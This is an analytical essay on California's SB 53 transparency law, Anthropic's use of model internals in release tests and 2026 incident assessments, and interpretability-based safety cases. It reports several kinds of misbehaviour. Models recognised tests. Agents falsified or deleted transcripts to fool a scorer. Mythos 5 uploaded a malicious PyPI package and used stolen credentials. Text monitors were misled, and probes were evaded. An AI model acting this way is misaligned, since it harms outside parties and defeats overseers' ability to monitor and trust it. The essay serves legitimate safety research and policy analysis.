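This argument is sensible if the evidence arrives. The July hack suggests that SB 53's definition of an incident is too narrow for that, and *Trust but Verify* itself says that California must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents and must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

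Another promised benefit is comparison between companies, but this depends on common testing methods. Suppose one company tests a model with its safeguards removed and finds that it can help with a cyberattack, while another tests only with safeguards on and finds no risk. Even if both publish honest summaries, the more careful company will look more dangerous. The Assembly's analysis shows that California did not try to prevent this. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) asks whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks.

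Critics also object that companies write these documents without a particular reader in mind. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions and need different facts. A benchmark score may help a researcher but probably means little to an investor or a policymaker. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure and is a client of Allison-Hope, so both have an interest in companies planning their reports more carefully. But Winecoff and Bogen reached a similar conclusion from 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 empirical papers. They concluded that no single form served every group equally well, and that the technical reports for models such as GPT-4, some over 50 pages long, could be valuable to researchers but inaccessible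 to everyone else.

SB 53 partly answers this objection by sending different documents to different readers. The public gets the framework and the transparency report, while emergency officials get incident reports and summaries of internal risks. It is less clear what decision the public documents should inform. A person choosing a chatbot is unlikely to read an assessment of biological weapons, and an expert who wants to check the assessment will need more than a summary. The most important readers may be journalists and rival laboratories, who can provide some accountability by publicising broken promises, but only where outsiders can check whether a promise was kept.

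### Transparency on the three tests

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, legislators, companies and policy researchers who disagreed about how dangerous AI is could all support laws requiring more disclosure. When State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a transparency requirement based on the work of the governor's own experts. Like the GDPR, these laws turn the shared word "transparency" into a legal requirement, but companies keep a great deal of freedom over what they write.

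The laws also provide, in effect, working definitions of transparency. Anyone can check whether a company published a report on time, and a regulator can compare a company's framework with what the company did. But these checks only measure compliance, and a report with little useful information can still comply. A definition based on transparency's effect would require that some reader could make a better decision after reading the document.

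The record is mixed on the third test. California's legislators recognised that disclosure alone would not be enough, and wrote into SB 53 that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. But they did not notice that their definition of an incident would exclude one of the first serious escapes until after it had happened. A buyer or an official could also mistake a complete system card for a sign that the company understands its model. Participants in the Data Cards studies said that known unknowns mattered to them as much as known facts. As a partial remedy, California or New York could therefore require each transparency report to state which of the model's important behaviours its developer cannot explain.

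## Anthropic's use of model internals in release tests and incident reports

None of the transparency laws requires a developer to examine its models' internals. Anthropic does so to check its tests before a release and, since the summer of 2026, to explain why some of its models broke into other organisations' computers. Readers now use its findings as evidence but cannot repeat the measurements.

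### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the signs of a test

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognized when it was being tested. Good safety scores could therefore be misleading, because the model might behave less safely outside tests.

This was why Anthropic ran the steering experiment that later impressed Google DeepMind's team. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives more details from the model's system card. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. The researchers steered it away from several patterns of activity that might represent this suspicion, and from random patterns as a control. One of the chosen patterns was the difference between its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario".

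Steering away from the chosen patterns made the model mention tests less often and, in some settings, misbehave more. Steering with random patterns had neither effect, so merely disturbing the network does not explain the change. Most settings produced misbehavior rates between 0% and 5%, and the rate of roughly 8% that Google DeepMind's team cited was among the highest.

The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. Henry describes this as a case where the test "said zero, and reading inside said otherwise". But the model's suspicion usually appeared in plain English, so discovering it did not require reading the internals. The researchers needed access to the internals to remove the suspicion and see what changed. This intervention provides stronger evidence than reading alone because it tests causation.

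The experiment did not establish how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, where few people try to trick it into misbehaving. The steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested, in which case the true effect would be larger. The patterns may also have represented something besides that awareness, such as general caution, and the random control cannot rule this out.

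The researchers also did not find that the model was scheming. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even in the worst setting, the model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also argued that test awareness was not the main reason for the model's better scores. The model had also improved on tests that it could not distinguish from real use.

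Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* drew the darker conclusion that the model had learned to recognise when someone was setting it up. It based this on another part of the card, which reported that the model's representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. That is plausible, but stronger representations show only that the model was processing more of whatever researchers had given those labels.

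### Internals in later system cards

Anthropic made the experiment routine. It repeated it for Claude Opus 4.5 and used internal features to investigate cases in which that model had deceived by omission. For Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, Anthropic monitored internal activity across training transcripts on a large scale. The card has separate sections on overly aggressive actions and on attempts to cover up wrongdoing.

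Many of the later findings concern awareness that a model does not put into words. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method for turning activations into text and found that the model had unspoken awareness of being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, reports that the resulting text referred to an evaluation on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, in 16% of tests of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations.

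The rate in real conversations is low, so the method evidently doesn't flag everything as a test. But most conversations look nothing like a benchmark problem. Comparing the benchmark with real programming sessions would better show whether the model was recognising tests or just a certain style of coding task.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, also showed awareness of being graded during training. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports from the system card that this awareness appeared in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. The model almost never mentioned it. It affected how the model presented its work, for example through extra hedging, but not the code. Anthropic similarly wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects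 on its behaviour so far.

The Mythos 5 card reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If the model is already aware of this, better instructions alone might not help.

This claim depends on what researchers count as awareness. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature like that could be active because the model is treating its own action as wrong, or because the action resembles many descriptions of wrongdoing in the training data. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the feature to test whether it affects the model's choices, but even a clear effect would not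 settle whether "aware" is the right word.

Evidence from model internals does not seem to have been decisive in Anthropic's overall risk judgments. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents in cybersecurity tests, which no examination of internals had predicted.

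### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

Written reasoning is still the easiest evidence to use because anyone can read it. OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning was not running when the company's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Henry, the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Newer models may give such monitors less to read. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 documents that Mythos 5.2 is skilled at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, if a model needs ten written steps to plan a break-in, a monitor has ten chances to notice. If its successor needs only two, the monitor may see only one harmless step before the attack.

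Some developers may also deliberately reduce their models' written reasoning. In his post *Red Alert* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI was trying a technique that would make its models reveal less of their thinking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, warns more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring methods could degrade as AI develops.

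Models can also tamper with their own transcripts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack, working from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages, and METR could not rule out having missed others that were harder to detect.

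Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Interpretability might have helped the investigation, but there is no sign that anyone was able to try it.

### How to turn activations into text, and how it goes wrong

Anthropic's main alternative is the natural language autoencoder, which uses one copy of a model to translate internal activity into text and another to translate the text back. Anthropic (2026) publicly introduced it as a method that "does speak for itself", unlike earlier tools whose output only trained researchers could interpret. The blog post on unspoken test awareness criticized the announcement for omitting three structural problems acknowledged in the research paper.

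The text is easy to read, which can make its errors harder to notice. Suppose a model is booking a train ticket, and the description reads "The user is buying a ticket to Leeds". If the activity encodes a purchase but no destination, the second copy may still rebuild most of that activity from the words "buying a ticket", so training does little to stop the first copy from adding the unsupported "to Leeds".

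There is some evidence that the descriptions carry real information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they studied. AI agents using the method were also better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. This shows that the descriptions help generate leads, which an investigator can check in other ways before relying on them.

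One check is to generate several descriptions of the same activity and keep only what recurs. This removes random inventions, though the same model writes every description and could make the same mistake each time. Anthropic's template lens provides more independent support. It averages the model's activity before a given word, such as "perhaps", across a large body of text, and measures how closely the model's current activity resembles that average. The lens gives only a score for each word, so its output cannot contain an invented story, but it also cannot show what any uncertainty is about.

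### What Anthropic claimed about its models' beliefs

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs. The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left them connected to it, and they broke into real systems.

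In its July report, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, in a much longer assessment that also disclosed a fourth incident. The company conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

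The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic examined that statement in several ways:

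| Method | Finding | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Read the written reasoning | It called the evidence simulated for 72% of actions and clearly real for 1% | Models do not write down everything they compute |
| Show each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5 | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems | The copies lacked the context of the original run |
| Interrupt the transcript with a question, described as private or not | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when it was private | Answers varied with the wording |
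| Template lens | Words of uncertainty were elevated at 11.6% of positions where the model called its environment simulated, against 8.2% in a control | The difference is small and single words are hard to interpret |
| Natural language autoencoder | A "this is real" signal accompanied 44 of 234 actions that mentioned a simulation | The descriptions may be invented |

The second method shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but misread it in context, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Another experiment supports Anthropic's second criticism, that the model was reckless. Just before the model committed to its plan, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that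 the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

None of those experiments required model internals. Anthropic used its interpretability tools to study a harder question, whether the model had doubts that it did not write down. Anthropic considered the results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

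That caution is justified. The autoencoder's signal appeared in 19% of the relevant actions, but Anthropic gives no comparable figure for runs where a model correctly says it is in a simulation. If the signal appeared in 15% of those, it would mean very little. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a "real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which might reflect a belief about the internet or might distinguish a working payment page from an error message.

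The autoencoder's descriptions also suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes rationalising. Anthropic asked the model follow-up questions and examined answers in which it called its actions harmless. For 103 of 2,430 such answers (4%), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned something like "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could be benign, because the model may have been openly writing an argument for continuing, which the description simply summarised.

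For the second incident, which involved an unnamed research model, Anthropic did compare answers where the model continued with answers where it stopped. The model often said it would stop if its target were real, then continued anyway. The rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of 210 such answers, and did not appear reliably in any answer where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But in that experiment, the model did something other than continue after only 15 of the answers promising to stop. If those 15 were the comparison group, fewer than one case would be expected at a rate of 5%, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference. Apart from one point in the original transcript, the tools detected no sign that this model was hiding a belief that its surroundings were real.

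The third case could be explained without hidden beliefs, since Claude Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company. It assumed that it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced how often the model acted from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has not examined it in the same depth.

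Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Written reasoning had some use even in July, when the mistake was to treat it as a direct report of belief without testing it. The case that biased reasoning and recklessness occurred would be nearly as strong without evidence from internals.

### How outsiders responded

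The July account encouraged people to see the incidents as a security problem. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compared them with the Hugging Face hack, which he had described as a story about containment. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was partly marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins when OpenAI had one.

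Coverage changed as Anthropic revised its explanation. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incidents in depth, and TechSpot reported its admission that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, noze stressed that the September assessment contradicted the July explanation. McKerchar's reading remains valid, since Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation would not have changed how the models reasoned.

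On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic has since assessed that incident too. AISI's primer defines monitorability in terms of a system's "actions, outputs, and other available evidence", which allows evidence from model internals but does not require it.

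Outside researchers can check only part of the September assessment. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute its reading of the written reasoning, but nobody can rerun the autoencoder without access to the model. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says METR's access includes transcripts and confidential conversations with staff, but does not mention activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models. Outsiders can use these to test how often the method produces false details, but not whether it did so in this assessment.

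### Monitors in production and the safety roadmap

The Mythos 5 incident also exposed a weakness in monitors that read text. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, though. The same monitor would have caught the unnamed research model largely because that model wrote about the harm.

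A monitor that reads activations does not have to rely on what a model says. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic also has monitors that halt test and training runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. These monitors look for specific events and could work without any insight into the model's thinking.

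False alarms are one reason to use several monitors in sequence. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions involve misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise 800 true alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones, which a person or another system then has to sort. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human staff.

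Probes can also fail when a model has learned to avoid them. Henry cites experiments in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over training. A developer has both, which supports Dario Amodei's warning about training a model on the results of a scan.

Anthropic's public safety roadmap commits the company to dated goals, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives those it has completed or changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic compared the two and declared the goal complete in October, ahead of the January 2027 deadline.

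Anthropic could set a similar standard for its 2027 interpretability goal by comparing how many planted faults auditors find with and without access to a model's internals.

### Evidence for a disputed belief

Anthropic's use of interpretability passes the test of joint action, because the researchers who study networks, those who audit models before release and those who investigate incidents now work on the same cases. Their results appear in documents that also serve as disclosures under California's law. Much of the incident work would have happened without interpretability tools, but the Sonnet 4.5 experiment required them because it depended on changing the model's internal activity.

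That experiment also has the best working definition, because the claim would have failed if suppressing the recognition of tests had changed nothing, or if random patterns had produced the same effect as that suppression. Under the incident assessment's rule, a rationalisation signal had to cover at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) in at least three of five descriptions to be counted. But the assessment has no rule for how many signals would show that a model believed something it did not write, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

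On the third test, Anthropic noticed the conflict late. It published an explanation that took "believed" to mean roughly what the model wrote, then replaced it six weeks later after testing whether the model's behaviour fitted. By then, journalists and analysts had already discussed the first version. The wording also differs between documents. In June, the Mythos 5 system card said that interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model is aware of its transgressions. In September, similar evidence about the same model only "weakly" suggested a gap between its words and its internal state. The two statements concern different behaviour and could both be right, but someone who read only the system card would expect far more certainty from these methods than Anthropic's investigators had.

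## Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case based on interpretability

In November 2024, Anthropic published a sketch of a hypothetical safety case that would rely mainly on evidence from inside the model. In it, the company described what interpretability would have to establish before anyone could use it to call a dangerous model safe. When Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5 in 2026, they instead used such evidence mainly to supplement tests of the model's behaviour.

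### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries in which failures can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for office workers to use". Narrower claims below it should together establish the main one, and evidence such as test results forms the bottom layer. Arguments connect the layers by explaining why the evidence supports a claim, or why the narrower claims are enough. Engineers often draw this as a diagram, in which they call the claims "goals" and the reasoning that divides a claim into parts "strategies".

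The arguments are the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI framework for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A model's failure in 50 hacking exercises, for example, would support that claim only if the exercises resembled real attacks, the testers gave the model suitable tools and the model was trying to succeed. Each condition is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

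*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI and distinguished four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to credible AI advisers. Evidence from model internals bears most directly on trustworthiness, because a model with hidden bad aims might behave perfectly in tests. It can also support a control argument if a monitor reads the model's activations and staff can intervene in time. This second use is less demanding because the developer has to show only that it would notice a harmful act, not that the model has no bad aims.

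UK AISI also distinguishes between using interpretability to detect misalignment and using it to remove misalignment. A developer who uses the same tool for both loses an independent check, for the reason Dario Amodei gave when he warned against training models on the results of a scan.

A safety case need not involve model internals at all. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a training game instead, and has four key claims:

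1. Training has nearly reached an equilibrium of the game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. Errors that rare cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The developer needs all four claims to be true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. Critics can therefore seriously damage a safety case by finding one weak claim.

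Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed too little from the engineers who invented safety cases. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI developers tend to write theirs when a model is ready for release. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests.

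### What the sketch tried to establish

The sketch was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic had not yet defined the measures for ASL-4, but suggested that they might depend on unsolved research, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to do certain catastrophic things.

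*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), by Roger Grosse, explored what a safety case for an ASL-4 model might look like. Such models might help with catastrophic cyberattacks or biological weapons, copy themselves onto other computers, or do AI research independently. They might also sabotage the tests meant to judge them. One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability, a second on controlling a model that might be malign, and the third on showing that training did not reward deception. Anthropic presented the sketches as examples rather than policy, and stated that none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

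Under the interpretability sketch, a developer would claim that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor. The monitor would watch features inside the model, and an alarm would lead to a detailed analysis of the session. This is a claim about detection, so it could be true of a model that wanted to do harm. To defend it, the developer would have to show roughly the following:

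1. Researchers can find features that indicate dangerous intentions.
2. The developer watches those features and responds when they activate.
3. The model cannot carry out sabotage without activating them.
4. The model cannot behave differently in tests and in use without the developer noticing.
5. The model cannot manipulate its own activations to hide from the monitor.
6. The whole method catches models that colleagues have deliberately made dangerous.

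### Finding features that almost never activate

The developer would look for features with sparse autoencoders or similar tools, and sort them by level of concern. A high-concern feature might represent the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If such features activated "more than a handful of times" in use, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. Medium-concern features, such as deception, matter only in some contexts, because a model may legitimately lie when it plays a character.

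The withdrawal rule is admirably definite, but it leaves almost no room for false alarms. If a company handles 100 million conversations a month and "a handful" means five, the rule allows the features to activate by mistake in at most one conversation in 20 million.

Another difficulty, according to *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, is that autoencoders learn features from examples in which those features occur, but a feature of high concern should almost never occur in ordinary use. To find one, researchers could study the model before its safety training, feed it transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, or prompt or steer it into misbehaving. They would then have to hope that the same feature activates when the finished model misbehaves on its own. Features of medium concern are easier to study. For example, researchers could learn a deception feature from a model playing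 a shady car salesman, then test whether the feature also activates when the model gives false assurances about code with a hidden flaw.

A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem and might prove impossible. It suggested that a rule could combine several features, for example by raising an alarm when a harmful plan is active but the model is not attributing it to a fictional character. That would reduce false alarms, but it could also miss a real attack if the model treated the situation as fictional. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation during its attack in 2026.

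### Does sabotage always need the same feature?

The central claim requires the monitored features to be necessary for sabotage. To test this, researchers would switch off a feature in a model that misbehaves and see whether the misbehaviour stops. One reader discussing *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on the forum LessWrong asked why such experiments should give anyone high confidence, since another combination of features might produce the same behaviour, or the researchers might have missed some relevant features.

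Suppose three models insert flaws into code, and switching off a "harmful plan" feature stops all three. This shows that they relied on the feature, but a fourth model might represent the same flaw as a clever shortcut and never activate the feature. The reader also expected the evidence to weaken as models became more capable, because they would find more ways to commit sabotage.

Another participant was more hopeful, on two conditions. The feature would have to be necessary in every case across a varied and realistic set of misbehaving models, and researchers would have to find it without much searching through those cases. The second condition guards against luck, because a one-in-a-million coincidence should occur about 30 times among the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in one model. If both conditions held, this participant would be more than 80% confident of catching any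 particular attempt at sabotage, and thought the risk could fall more than fivefold if the developer then shut the model down. But they thought it unlikely that anyone would find such a feature.

The sketch also depends on what happens after an alarm. A reader said the developer should state explicitly that reviewers would recognise very bad behaviour in a flagged session and that they would stop it before it did harm. The first claim is not obvious, since Anthropic's transcript monitor missed nearly all of Mythos 5's attack.

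### Tests, concealment and planted faults

To show that a model's good behavior is not limited to tests, researchers would steer the features that represent being tested and check whether its behavior changes. Anthropic later did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and exposed a weakness in its own tests. One reader asked why researchers would need to show this if the monitor also runs in everyday use. A plausible answer is that researchers choose which features to monitor and set the alarm thresholds during testing, so a model that behaved differently then could leave them monitoring the wrong things.

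The developer would also have to assume that a model cannot learn to hide its activations unless training gives it a signal about them. Anthropic admitted that it had no clear picture of how to justify this. A simple experiment suggested in the LessWrong discussion is to ask a model for a guide to San Francisco while it activates its "Golden Gate Bridge" feature as little as possible, and to see whether larger models do better. Bailey and colleagues succeeded in defeating a probe, but they relied on access to the probe or control over training, so their result does not refute the assumption. It does show why the sketch's general precautions included not training on the features that a safety case needs.

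The last step is a game in which a red team secretly builds a misaligned model, such as a "sleeper agent" that behaves well until a trigger appears, and a blue team tries to catch it. Researchers call such deliberately faulty models "model organisms". The sketch's hypothetical game used three, which a reader criticised as too few. A method that catches 70% of misaligned models would still catch all three about a third of the time.

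Anthropic now has better material in AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that it released in March 2026 and lists on its *Alignment Science Blog*. If a method caught all 56, and they were a fair sample, its true detection rate would probably be at least 95%. However, these are still planted faults. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on an audit of models that it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. It concluded that its pre-release checks would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to do the same. The 2024 sketch was mainly about models that conceal their aims, which would be a harder test.

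### How far probes carry over

A developer could build this kind of monitor with any classifier that reliably recognised dangerous intentions, not only with a sparse autoencoder. Probes are simpler and need less compute. In April 2024, according to the *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic researchers found that simple probes could detect when sleeper agents were about to behave dangerously. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as a boring technique that works.

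A probe is much less certain to work in settings unlike the one where researchers trained it. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes, and that researchers have to choose the training data carefully. A probe trained on true and false statements about geography, for example, may learn to recognise falsehood instead of the intention to deceive. It would then flag a model's honest mistakes and miss cases where the model misleads someone with carefully chosen facts. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with probes built on readable features are another reason for doubt.

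The sleeper agents were also artificial. Researchers had planted the dangerous behaviour, so they knew exactly when the probe should respond. Nobody has a comparable collection of models that developed hidden bad aims by accident. Goldowsky-Dill noted that a developer could catch the first model that schemed against it and test on that, but called this "a risky game to be playing".

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

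In May 2025, about two weeks after Amodei's essay, Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He criticised a view he had once held, that developers have to look inside a model because a deceptive one can easily fake its output but not its internal activity. Nanda accepted that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thought that people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Its tools make errors even when a model is hiding nothing, and superposition makes the internal activity hard to separate into parts.

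The most important problem for a safety case is that researchers can find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asked whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure. He concluded that neither looking inside models nor testing their behaviour was on course to give highly reliable protection against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard of reliability.

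One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest. This would solve the problem in principle, but another participant said that existing explanations covered perhaps 20% to 50% of even the small pieces of a model that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that current tools could include unexplained content in the parts that researchers think they understand. A different reader thought developers don't need to prove that a model never deceives, only to know whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling. That would help a company compare one generation of models with the next, but it would be less reassuring about a single model that could do catastrophic damage with one deception.

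Nanda's conclusion is a forecast, and he said he could not predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover. That possibility is no longer remote, since Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem in alignment. He also suggested that monitoring models' written reasoning was an easier way to make progress, which looks less attractive now that some newer models write down less of their reasoning. But the weaker case for monitoring does not make interpretability more reliable, so his main argument still stands.

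### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a detector carries over to real cases. A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has hidden bad aims. Its detector catches 80% of models with such aims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The detector does not flag the new model.

Of 10,000 models in the same position, 500 would have bad aims, and the detector would miss 100 of them. Of the 9,500 without bad aims, 9,025 would get a clean result. That makes 9,125 clean results, of which 100 are wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance that this model has bad aims from 5% to about 1.1%.

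The developer measured the 80% on planted faults, however. If the detector catches only 20% of real cases, it misses 400 of the 500 and the clean result means much less:

| | Catches 80% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results for models with bad aims | 100 | 400 |
| Clean results for other models | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Chance of bad aims after a clean result | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Chance of bad aims after an alarm | 46% | 17% |

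A developer who considers the two detection rates equally likely should put the chance after a clean result at about 2.7%. A clean result would lower it to 0.1% only if the detector caught about 98% of real cases. Showing that with the usual 95% confidence would take 149 successes in a row on realistic cases.

The last row of the table gives a reason to run even the weak detector. An alarm would more than triple the developer's estimate, which should be enough to delay a release while somebody investigates.

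### How a useful tool can increase the danger

Barez and colleagues list "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, along with failure in use, exploitation by attackers and the diversion of resources from other work. A team with partial understanding may correctly identify one deception feature but miss another that does the same job. A team may also mislabel a feature as "harmful intent" when it responds to descriptions of crime, in which case a clean result is little evidence about the model's intentions.

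Either mistake is dangerous mainly when it leads the developer to relax another safeguard. Suppose human reviewers would prevent half of the harm from a model with bad aims. With the reviewers and no detector, the chance of harm in the example is at most 2.5%. If the developer dismisses the reviewers after a clean result from the weak detector, the chance could be as high as 4.2%, so the product becomes more dangerous even though the result provides some real evidence of safety.

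Safety engineers know this problem from other industries. Feakins and colleagues call safety cases "paper safety" when they merely confirm what the organisation already wanted to believe.

### Why imperfect evidence still helps

Nanda still recommended that developers use interpretability as part of a portfolio of imperfect safeguards, where it would provide a signal that does not fail in the same circumstances as the others. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) similarly proposed that developers set up several ways to catch misalignment and correct it when they find it.

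The arithmetic supports this if the safeguards fail independently. A second detector in the example might also catch 80% of bad models and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, clean results from both reduce the chance that the model has bad aims from 5% to about 0.2%. If the two detectors always miss the same models, the second clean result adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 1.1%, where the first result left it.

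Developers should therefore combine methods with different weaknesses. A model can mislead a text monitor with a false description of its surroundings, as Mythos 5 did, but the description might not mislead a probe. The probe may miss a new kind of deception that is obvious from the text. Two probes trained on the same examples would be a much worse pair, although a safety case could list them as two pieces of evidence.

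### What Anthropic requires now

Anthropic has moved towards such combinations. In 2025 it produced a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that the company had planned to make three largely independent arguments, namely that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried. Interpretability might have contributed to the argument about intentions.

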